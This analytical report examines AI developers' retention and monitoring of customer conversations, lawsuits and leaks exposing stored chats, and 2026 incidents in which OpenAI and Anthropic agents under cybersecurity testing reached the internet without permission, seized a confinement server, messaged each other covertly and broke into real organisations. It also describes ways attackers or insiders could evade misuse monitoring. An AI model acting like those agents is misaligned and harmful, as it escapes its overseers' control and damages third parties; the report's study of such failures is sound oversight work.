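Anthropic says that Google Cloud customers have to enable retention and that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Microsoft applies the setting to a whole Azure subscription, so a customer with ZDR has to create a separate subscription to use a Covered Model. Anthropic does not say in its article where Microsoft customers' retained data is stored. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the retained data itself.

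The later arrangement on Bedrock is better for confidentiality, but it divides the evidence between Anthropic and Amazon. If an attacker does half the work through Anthropic's API and half through Bedrock, Anthropic's reviewers can examine only the first half and Amazon's only the second. Unless the companies compare what they find, both may miss the attack.

### What customers objected to

One objection was that Anthropic had changed a settled agreement. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that the requirement overrode existing zero-retention contracts. Customers could keep zero retention only by staying with older Claude models.

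Securosis said that if Anthropic could read a company's prompts, Anthropic became a sub-processor, meaning another business that handles personal data on the company's behalf. The company might then have to amend contracts, update its published list of sub-processors and reconsider its legal basis for each use of the model. European customers also had to consider the US CLOUD Act, which can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

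AWS also drew criticism for how it introduced the change. Securosis complained that one command could switch a whole account to data sharing, possibly before the customer's security team knew the option existed. AWS had designed a policy that let administrators block this, but published the instructions only after the launch. Its October documentation includes that policy and another that permits retention but forbids human review. If an administrator applies either policy, Fable 5 will not run under the standard terms.

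Customers' objections appear narrower in Anthropic's account of its conversations with them. Banks and other regulated businesses, which already monitor their staff for insider threats, generally understood the value of retention but objected to an outsider holding and reading the data. Strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and a customer's own staff may already have the necessary training and clearance. Customers can also have to notify every client when they add another company that stores data.

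Anthropic has an interest in this reading because its new product solves the problem described. But the objection is reasonable even for a customer that trusts Anthropic completely. A bank may want someone to look for stolen credentials but have no lawful way to let an Anthropic employee read the conversation.

Regulation allowed retention in some cases. Health-care organisations can use Covered Models under Anthropic's agreement for protected health data if they accept the 30-day retention. The available routes include Anthropic's chat service and a specially configured API.

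### Two ways to leave the data with the customer

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. In both designs, automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests, but the developer's staff cannot read the requests, even after the systems flag something.

The table describes an EFS customer that uses all the privacy options. Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separately, so other customers may choose only one or two. The details of EFS alerts come from its November release, as reported in Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* and Metz's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

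| | OpenAI: Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of content | Customer's infrastructure; in August OpenAI was also developing storage on its own servers | Customer's own cloud account |
| Encryption keys | Customer, including for content on OpenAI's servers | Customer |
| What the developer learns from a flag | Category and severity of the activity | An alert and monitoring metadata, without prompts or outputs |
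| Who investigates | Customer, which may choose to share evidence with OpenAI | Customer, which reports back to Anthropic |
| Who can enforce | OpenAI, using the signal; the customer can appeal | Customer decides how to respond to an alert; the September announcement gives no separate rule for Anthropic |

OpenAI is clearer than Anthropic about enforcement. Anthropic emphasised in September that flags would go directly to customers. In November Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the company would get an alert too. It remains unclear what Anthropic would do if a customer ignored that alert.

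OpenAI's existing exception for images of suspected child sexual abuse, which US law requires it to report, still applies.

### One attack under both designs

Suppose a thief buys stolen credentials for four employee accounts at an engineering company called Tarn Instruments and uses them to attack a hospital. The thief uses the first account to ask an AI model to identify the software running on a list of servers, and the second to ask which weakness a recent security patch fixed. A week later, the thief uses the third to request a script that tests whether the patch is installed on those servers. The thief uses the fourth to request a program that compresses a folder and uploads it in small pieces.

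An engineer could have an honest reason for any of these requests. Classifiers that check each one as it arrives might still stop the third, but suppose they let all four through.

Under Anthropic's June rule, its systems could connect the accounts through the server addresses and flag the conversations. An approved reviewer would read them, see that the servers belonged to a hospital, and have enough evidence to suspend the accounts. The reviewer might also be able to warn the hospital.

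With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's automated system makes the same connection using the content that Tarn stores. Tarn's security team receives the full alert, questions the four employees and discovers the theft. OpenAI learns only that the system found, for example, high-severity cyber activity. It can act against Tarn, but it does not know that a hospital is the target or that Tarn is also a victim.

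With EFS, monitoring software scans the data in Tarn's cloud account and creates a "Safety Case". This record lists the type of harm, its status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but none of their text. Tarn's staff use the identifiers to find the conversations, then report their conclusion to Anthropic. If Tarn uses Claude through Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays in that company's environment.

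When investigating an alert, Tarn's staff can find out within minutes that one of the four employees is on holiday, which Anthropic or OpenAI might take days to establish. But the customer now has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Turow describes "occasional 15-minute scans", so there may also be a delay before an alert is raised. If an alert arrives on Friday evening and nobody opens it until Monday, the thief can carry on all weekend.

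The attack is harder to detect if two of the stolen accounts belong to Tarn and two to another company, because each company's storage then holds records of only half of it. Anthropic and OpenAI could compare alerts from different customers, but there is nothing to compare if neither half looks suspicious enough to produce an alert. Both announcements mention misuse across accounts, but neither explains whether the system can connect accounts at different customers when each customer holds its own data and keys. With 30 days of data on its own servers, Anthropic could at least search both halves together.

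It becomes harder still if Tarn's head of security is the attacker. That person may control the storage and the keys, receives the alert, and can close it as an authorised test. Anthropic would have its own alert and a reassuring report. OpenAI could act on its signal, but the attacker would choose what to submit in the appeal. Both companies restrict these arrangements to eligible customers. This screening should exclude many criminals but is unlikely to detect an insider at a respectable firm. Sending serious alerts to two people in different departments would be an easy precaution.

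### What the developer can no longer check

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* goes too far in claiming that EFS gives customers "complete privacy", equivalent to ZDR. Under ordinary ZDR, the developer discards the content after processing the request. With EFS, a copy exists for 30 days, and the customer has to store it where Anthropic's systems can monitor it, as The Stack notes. A hacker might steal that copy from the customer, or a court might order the customer to produce it. EFS provides the privacy from Anthropic's employees that many customers wanted, but it also creates a record that they previously did not have to keep.

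Even when customers hold the encryption keys, they must let the monitoring software decrypt their data, because it needs readable text to compare the meaning of two conversations. They then have to trust the software to send out only the alert. OpenAI similarly says its systems analyse the content, discard it and keep only narrow signals about abuse. As announced, neither design lets customers verify this themselves.

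The loss of evidence matters more for safety. Anthropic acknowledges that human review of flagged conversations helps confirm misuse and clear false positives. Under EFS, customers do that review. Suppose they receive 100 alerts and report that 90 were false alarms. The detector may be poor, or busy security teams may be closing alerts without reading them. Anthropic should fix the detector in the first case and press customers to read the alerts in the second, but it can't tell from the count alone which has happened.

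Missed attacks are even harder to study, because Anthropic's reviewers have no unflagged conversations to sample. The company also doesn't use this content to train its models or classifiers. It could stage attacks with volunteer customers and measure how many trigger an alert, but this would only test attacks that someone had already thought of.

Pogorelec reports that EFS also looks for agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software vulnerability to get into a database. The customer can stop the agent and repair the damage, but Anthropic has to find out why Claude did it. Its researchers would normally start with the transcript, which they cannot open unless the customer shares it.

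OpenAI has a similar difficulty with enforcement. A customer's refusal to share its conversations may look suspicious, because a wrongly suspended customer has good reason to share the ones that clear it. But a law firm might refuse because its conversations are privileged. OpenAI would then have to either suspend the customer based only on a category and a severity rating, or risk leaving an attacker with access to the model.

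### Exemptions while customers waited

EFS was not ready when Anthropic announced it. In the meantime, the company offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and later on Fable 5.2, for their internal business applications. Some companies that build products on Claude may extend the option to their business customers. Everyone else remained under the 30-day rule.

Anthropic kept its live classifiers, usage policy and enforcement systems in place for all traffic. The classifiers can still block a dangerous request immediately, which matters a great deal for a model with strong cyber abilities. Anthropic can also withdraw the exemption.

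However, Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding the data is "not sufficient", and it had gone back to doing roughly that for exempt customers. The exemption is easier to defend for a bank's internal use than for an unknown customer, because the bank has probably been through some vetting and is unlikely to be planning an attack. But vetting does little against stolen credentials, and Anthropic had cited the theft of enterprise customers' credentials as one of its reasons for monitoring.

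Anthropic presumably judged the temporary risk acceptable. It has not published the number of exempt customers or their share of traffic, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap in coverage was.

### Rollout to late November and Private Inference

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, after private testing by Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe. It covers Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, but not yet Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic does not charge for it, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers, which Turow expects to cost very little compared with their other cloud bills.

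OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report. The company had promised a technical white paper that month, but the report, from late November, does not mention one, so it is unclear whether OpenAI published it. The white paper would matter because OpenAI's August post explains who can see the content but gives few details of how the software gets access or how well it detects misuse.

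On 25 November Altman announced a trial of another OpenAI product, Private Inference. Inference is how a model turns a prompt into an answer. The two designs above restrict access to stored content, but the model must first process the prompt, normally in the memory of the developer's or cloud company's machines. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, explains that the new product will keep prompts and responses encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, so that OpenAI cannot read them at this stage either.

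This approach, known as confidential computing, usually relies on a check called remote attestation. The hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the chip. The customer's system compares that measurement with the one it expects and releases the data only if they match. If OpenAI changed the software to copy prompts elsewhere, the measurement would change, and the customer could refuse to send any data.

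Attestation could also make safety monitoring easier to trust, because a customer could check that the approved monitoring program is running. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such technology can improve both privacy and safety. But a matching measurement only identifies the program. Someone still has to inspect the program to establish that it sends out only limited alerts, and test whether it catches attacks.

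Private Inference was still an early trial with a small group of customers. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, participants, launch date or price. The head of the project said OpenAI was acquiring more confidential-computing capacity to expand the service.

### The incentive to monitor less than a rival

In a report quoted by Metz, Anthropic had predicted that retention would be unpopular and would threaten its commercial success, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI did not follow. In its August post, it mentioned that some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, and promised to keep offering ZDR.

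Anthropic announced EFS 13 days later. The timing suggests competitive pressure, but OpenAI's post cannot fully explain the decision. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers, which must have taken longer than two weeks, and Bloomberg had reported in August that Anthropic was building such a system. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* adds that OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, a model with "critical" cyber capabilities. Regulated businesses would soon have had a strong alternative without Anthropic's retention rule.

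Developers have an incentive to offer less monitoring partly because customers bear costs that benefit others. In the invented attack, Tarn pays for storing data, updating contracts and answering alerts, while much of the benefit goes to the hospital, which may have no relationship with the AI developer. Tarn has its own reason to want stolen credentials found, but less reason to want a system that might report misconduct by its own managers. Developers competing for Tarn's business will therefore tend to offer good protection against outsiders and be more cautious about investigating Tarn itself.

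Customers can also compare retention terms much more easily than detection rates. They can read in the contract whether the developer will store prompts, but they have no simple way to find out how many attacks the monitoring misses. False alarms are obvious to the people who have to answer them. A developer could therefore make its product more attractive by raising the threshold for an alert, and customers might wrongly take the drop in alerts as a sign of accuracy.

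Even so, competition left more automated monitoring in place than there had been before June. OpenAI's earlier ZDR safeguards evaluated each interaction individually, and Private Safety Processing adds automated checks across interactions. EFS customers also get more automated monitoring than they had under ordinary ZDR. But for these customers, Anthropic gave up having its own staff read flagged conversations, which is the best way to find out whether a flag was right.

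## Lawsuits and leaks that exposed stored user data

Some businesses that objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule worried that others might obtain the stored conversations. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted, and later ordered it to give opposing lawyers 20 million conversations. The same year, someone stole data about OpenAI's API customers from one of OpenAI's suppliers, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, left chat records in a database that anyone on the internet could open.

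### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeated them to users. Other news companies and authors brought similar cases, and a federal court in New York is handling them together. ChatGPT's logs were obvious evidence, but OpenAI was deleting some of them under its usual data retention rules.

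The news companies asked the court in January 2025 to stop the deletions. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Output Preservation ‘Unprecedented’ Privacy Violation*, the court at first refused and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the data. But on 13 May, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, told OpenAI in an *Order* (2025) to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

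The order covered people on ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, so a large firm on Enterprise kept the control over deletion that a small firm on Team lost. The order also had no effect on API customers with ZDR, because OpenAI had no stored data of theirs to preserve.

At a hearing on 27 May, Wang said that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). In June OpenAI (2025) objected to the district judge, Sidney Stein, that the order disregarded its users' decisions about their own privacy. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he reasoned that one could infer that some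 users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is plausible, but people also delete chats about illness, money and their marriages, and the order required OpenAI to keep all of those too.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites that the news companies had named.

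OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the remaining data comes from April to September 2025. The April chats were presumably still awaiting deletion when the May order arrived. OpenAI stores this data separately, and only a small, audited legal and security team may access it, solely to meet legal obligations. The order therefore increased the amount of private material OpenAI held, but its safety reviewers could not use the preserved chats, even to investigate misuse that had built up slowly over that summer.

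### Twenty million conversations as evidence

The news companies also wanted to read chats, and OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion. By July 2025 they were asking for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with personal details removed. The plaintiffs accepted this as a first step.

In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. On 7 November Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and she later refused to reconsider. OpenAI appealed to Stein, who upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

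The two sides disagreed about whether conversations unrelated to newspapers were relevant. OpenAI argued in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that the order would expose tens of millions of highly personal conversations from people with no connection to the lawsuit. The plaintiffs wanted their experts to study how ChatGPT drew on news content and how often it attributed false statements to their publications, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

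A search for known text finds copied paragraphs but could easily miss a paraphrase or an invented quotation. If OpenAI had chosen the search terms and supplied only the matches, the plaintiffs could not have checked what the search missed. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) makes a similar point about who controls the tools. The judges also accepted that unrelated chats might help OpenAI, because its fair use defence depends on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. Safety reviewers likewise need unflagged conversations to see how people ordinarily use a model.

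Wang relied on three privacy safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting what the lawyers could do with the data. OpenAI compared the case to one about secretly recorded phone calls. Stein rejected the comparison because ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily and nobody disputed that the company held them lawfully. He also found no rule requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method. His reasoning is sound on how OpenAI got the conversations, but has less bearing on how much they reveal. People who asked ChatGPT about a rash in 2023 agreed to share that with OpenAI, but probably few of them expected a newspaper's lawyers to read it.

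In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI confirms that it complied, with access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material not directly relevant to the case. OpenAI also complains that both the Times and Wang cited Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another lawsuit, so one developer's concession can apparently weaken another's objection.

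In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as anonymous and recently discovered. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that they date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block copied text. The 88 million probably include a set of 78 million that OpenAI had compiled for its own tests.

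Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that, as of 2 November 2026, the parties to the lawsuit were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide the case without a trial. In late November, OpenAI's own account of the lawsuit listed no decision on the sanctions the plaintiffs had requested in July, though it mostly records events that favour the company.

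### What the dispute revealed about OpenAI's logs

The News Plaintiffs' request for sanctions (2026) contains more detail about OpenAI's logs than the company has published. It needs some caution because it is one side's argument and many passages are blacked out.

According to the motion, OpenAI keeps its logs in searchable "30-day tables", then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. The plaintiffs say that after the Times sued, OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer conversations on at least 24 occasions, making them unsearchable. An OpenAI witness, Vincent Monaco, said in August 2025 that he knew of no earlier successful attempt to retrieve individual conversations from the main offline store.

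If this is right, the retention period alone doesn't show what data a safety team can use. A chat from six months ago may still appear in the user's account but be very hard to find in a search across all users. A quarterly review could then face a practical 30-day limit, even for conversations that OpenAI is free to keep for years. The plaintiffs also quote OpenAI as saying that it had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs. Anyone reviewing old incidents would need to know, for example, whether an empty field meant that a classifier had found nothing or had never run.

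The plaintiffs say OpenAI had assembled the 78 million conversations, with identifying details removed, by June 2023, and used them to test how often its models repeated copyrighted text. They accuse the company of falsely telling the court that it could not run such searches. OpenAI replied that the copies came from the same body of conversations as the 20-million-conversation sample and were not a new source. In either case, OpenAI was able to build a large, lasting dataset to study a risk it cared about. A safety team could presumably do the same for other harms, but the copies would also be available to future plaintiffs.

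The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and therefore had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample. In February 2026, Wang described compliance with her order as an "ongoing issue".

### Why removing names may not hide the writer

De-identification software looks for direct identifiers such as names, phone numbers and account numbers, but a combination of ordinary facts in a conversation can still identify its writer. The Decoder notes that ChatGPT logs often run to more than 5,000 words and may include addresses or passwords, so the software has a lot to find.

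In an invented example, software has removed a woman's name, street and employer from a chat. She still mentions that she teaches at a secondary school, has twins and is being treated for breast cancer, and her remark about a closed bridge reveals her town. If the town has 100 secondary-school teachers and 3% have twins, about three people fit even without the cancer detail. A colleague would recognize her at once and could then read whatever else she told the chatbot.

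People have been identified from search records even after their names were removed, and a search usually contains far less explanation than a chat. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by roughly 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. New York Times reporters soon traced one set to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly through searches for services in her town and for people with her surname.

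Removing more identifying details makes the data less useful. On 15 December 2025 OpenAI produced its sample with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. Safety researchers would face the same problem. To judge whether a chatbot encouraged someone's delusion, a reviewer needs to know what the person believed, and that detail may identify them.

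Judge Wang relied on the smaller sample and the protective order as well as on anonymisation, so Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) overstates her position when it accuses her of assuming that anonymisation solves everything. Anyone could access AOL's data, but only the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and technical consultants may examine OpenAI's. Those restrictions probably protect users more than the redactions do, but they depend on a few dozen people following them.

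### Publication in the Tumbler Ridge cases

Removing names from chats does not protect a user whose identity is the reason for the lawsuit. On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered most of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations with ChatGPT to be made public, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The province of British Columbia, a school district and private plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over its failure to alert the police. Their complaints describe the chats, and OpenAI had asked to keep those passages sealed.

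OpenAI based its case for secrecy on the Canadian police investigation, privacy considerations in British Columbia and a US law on stored communications. Corley rejected all three arguments. No Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy, and the provincial government opposed it. She allowed redactions only for one person's name and for practical instructions on making explosives or other weapons. She set 8 December for filing the public versions.

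This disclosure may help safety, because it let outsiders compare what the attacker wrote with OpenAI's decision not to contact the police. It also gives other developers' lawyers reason for concern, because investigating a worrying account creates a record of what the company's staff knew. Some lawyers may advise their clients to investigate less or write less down, which would make later reviews harder.

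### The theft from Mixpanel

Mixpanel is an analytics company that recorded how people used the website where OpenAI's API customers manage their accounts. On 9 November 2025 it learned that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. It gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day. Neither company said how long the attacker had access.

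According to OpenAI's notice, the data could include a customer's name, email address, approximate location, browser, operating system, referring website, and user or organisation ID. It did not include chats, API requests, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI did not publish the number of people affected.

A leak that contains no conversations can still create work for a safety team. In this case, the main danger was phishing. A thief who knows that someone manages an API account, and knows the account's ID, can write them a convincing message asking them to log in. If the phishing succeeds, the thief could then misuse the model through a legitimate customer's account, one of the threats Anthropic cited when it introduced 30-day retention.

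Mixpanel ended active sessions, reset its employees' passwords and hired outside investigators. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said it would review its other suppliers and raise its security requirements for them. OpenAI could have reduced the damage beforehand by giving Mixpanel a random code for each customer instead of a name, because an analytics company does not need names to count how many people click a button.

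### The open DeepSeek database

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, an inexpensive reasoning model. That month, the cloud-security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's public-facing systems and within minutes found a database that required no password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Wiz published its findings on 29 January.

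The figure counts log lines, so it does not show how many chats or users were exposed. It is also unclear how long the database was exposed. The earliest logs dated from 6 January, 23 days before Wiz's announcement, but the database may have become accessible from the internet at any point before Wiz found it.

Wiz's chief technology officer told Reuters that DeepSeek closed the database less than an hour after Wiz alerted it. He thought others had probably found the database too, because it was so easy to find. DeepSeek does not appear to have published an explanation or described any further changes.

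The database gave visitors full control over its operations, so they could alter the logs as well as read them. Someone could have deleted the record of an attack or inserted a false one. After a leak like this, safety reviewers can't be sure that nobody altered the logs they depend on while the database was exposed.

### Safeguards and their cost to safety reviewers

A court order, a theft at a supplier and a badly configured server can each expose stored user data in a different way, so a safeguard that works well against one may do nothing against another.

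| Safeguard | Court order | Theft from a supplier | Developer's own misconfiguration | Cost to safety reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter retention | Helps with data already deleted, but a court can halt further deletion | Helps only if the supplier deletes its copy too | Limits how many days of logs are exposed | Fewer past conversations to search |
| Less data sent to suppliers | No effect on what the developer holds | Very effective | No effect | Almost none |
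| Encryption | Little help if the developer has the keys | Helps if the supplier never needs to read the data | Helps if the keys are stored elsewhere | None if reviewers can decrypt; otherwise they cannot read conversations |
| Access logs | Show who opened preserved data | Help establish what the thief took | Can show whether strangers found the data, if they cannot edit the log | Almost none |

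Developers have little reason to delay the cheapest of these safeguards. Sending suppliers fewer personal details would have made the Mixpanel breach much less serious, with no loss to OpenAI's safety teams. Tamper-proof access logs cost little and make it easier to justify giving reviewers access, though they only reveal a leak after it has happened.

Shortening retention is a harder choice. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that companies should not keep data longer than they need it. How long they need it depends on the use. A billing team may need a record for a day, while an investigator tracing a slow attack may need it for three months. The May 2025 order also showed that a court can suspend a company's promise to delete data quickly. Only data the company never stored, as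 with ZDR, was entirely beyond the order's reach.

Encryption can limit reviewers' access the most, depending on who holds the keys. If the developer holds them, its reviewers can work as before, but a court can order the company to decrypt the messages. If only users or business customers hold them, the developer's reviewers can't read the messages, and a court would have to seek readable text elsewhere. In November 2025 OpenAI responded to the production order by promising to speed up work on encryption that would make ChatGPT messages unreadable even to the company. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to life, might reach a small team of human reviewers.

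That plan would protect users against all three risks, but it might hide problems like the GPT-4o update's flattery. Flattery is neither serious misuse nor an obvious threat to life, so human reviewers might never see a conversation full of it. OpenAI would have to rely on automated graders, volunteers and complaints to notice the problem.

A developer that keeps its own keys could reduce the loss by retaining different amounts of data for different purposes. For example, it might keep all API content for 7 days and a random 1% of conversations for 90 days. At any time it would hold about 7.8 days' worth of content, roughly a quarter of what it would hold under a 30-day rule. A quarterly review would have unflagged conversations from all three months, enough to estimate how often a common problem occurs. But the sample would contain, on average, one-fifth of a conversation from an attack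 spread across 20 conversations, so investigators would have to detect the attack within the first week.

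## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026 and how long they took to reach reviewers

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible on 20 July, more than a week after the break-in began. In June, OpenAI agents had also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, starting in April.

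### The delays compared

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates for the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives those for the three breaches. The table gives each delay in days from the start of the incident. If only the month is known, it gives the shortest and longest possible delay. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

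| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Internal testing | – | Testing with an outside partner |
| When it happened | 11–13 July | June | From April |
| First to notice | Hugging Face | – | Anthropic |
| Developer found out | 20 July (9 days) | August (32–91 days) | 24 July (85–114 days for the earliest) |
| Developer told those affected | 20 July (9 days) | 10 September (72–101 days) | 27 July (88–117 days); one organisation still not reached on 30 July |
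| Public found out | 16 July from Hugging Face (5 days); 21 July from OpenAI (10 days) | – | 30 July (91–120 days) |

In the Hugging Face case and the earliest Anthropic breach, most of the delay came before the developer knew anything was wrong. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link, and Anthropic contacted the three organisations after a weekend. A legal reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would have saved very little time in either case. It could have helped more in the Medicare case, where OpenAI waited between 10 and 40 days after learning of the access.

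A delay in telling the victim can cause further harm. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude extracted passwords and keys from a company's systems, and the company had no reason to change them until it knew they had been taken.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face found the intrusion and stopped it without help. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it had already reported it to the police but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

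By then, OpenAI's staff had received three warnings about the behaviour that led to the attack. Around 26 May, 46 days before the attack began, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI does not report what the team did in response.

On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and found that agents were exchanging messages through a shared server. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

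The third warning came on 5 July, after agents overloaded the same server and it failed. This time responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server with new restrictions. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, although the responders on 27 June had already identified it. Eight days later, the information had still not reached those with the authority to keep the tests closed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

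The decision on 27 June can reasonably be defended. Agents taking a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert about hacking may look like evidence that the test is working. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff received, but if there were dozens a week, this one may not have stood out. The defence is much weaker for 5 July, when responders knew that agents had taken over a server meant to help confine them.

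OpenAI finally discovered its connection to the attack on Hugging Face while investigating something else. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its security tool detected unusual activity by agents in OpenAI's own research systems, which had played no part in the attack. Staff investigating this activity found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that one of OpenAI's server names appeared in its own investigation. Each company had only part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker by comparing records.

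### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

OpenAI's public statement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had found all three incidents by 24 July. It eventually reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs involved unauthorised access to real organisations.

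Evidence of the earliest incident had been in Anthropic's records for about three months before a search found it, which took about a day. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped it notice sooner, and that it and Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environments, could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the six relevant runs among the 141,006. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Searching every run for signs of internet access was much more likely to find them, but Anthropic believed its test environments had no internet access, so it had little reason to search until OpenAI's announcement.

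Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face had detected an intrusion into its own systems within days, but it is a technology company whose security staff were looking for attacks. A developer that waits for complaints will tend to hear only from victims with good security.

In one incident, a Claude model published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's automated security removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. PyPI could not tell that the package came from a test at Anthropic, so the removal limited the damage but did not alert Anthropic.

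### How far tests bear on customer use

The July intrusion and Anthropic's three breaches happened during testing. Some of the earlier warnings at OpenAI came from training, where agents began leaving messages for one another in May. None of these agents was working for a customer or doing ordinary work for the developer's staff. It is unclear whether the agent that entered the Medicare portal was being tested, trained or used at the time.

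The records in these cases are the same kind of agent action log as deployment telemetry, though they are not strictly deployment telemetry themselves. They are good evidence of whether a developer reads its logs and acts on what it finds, but weaker evidence of how quickly it would notice the same behaviour in a customer's agent, because both companies had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

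Both companies say those safeguards would have helped. Anthropic claims that the protections on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran an automated reviewer, which checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen, on some of the recorded runs. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These claims are plausible, but they come from the developers. OpenAI recommends this reviewer to customers but does not require it, so some customers' agents may run without it.

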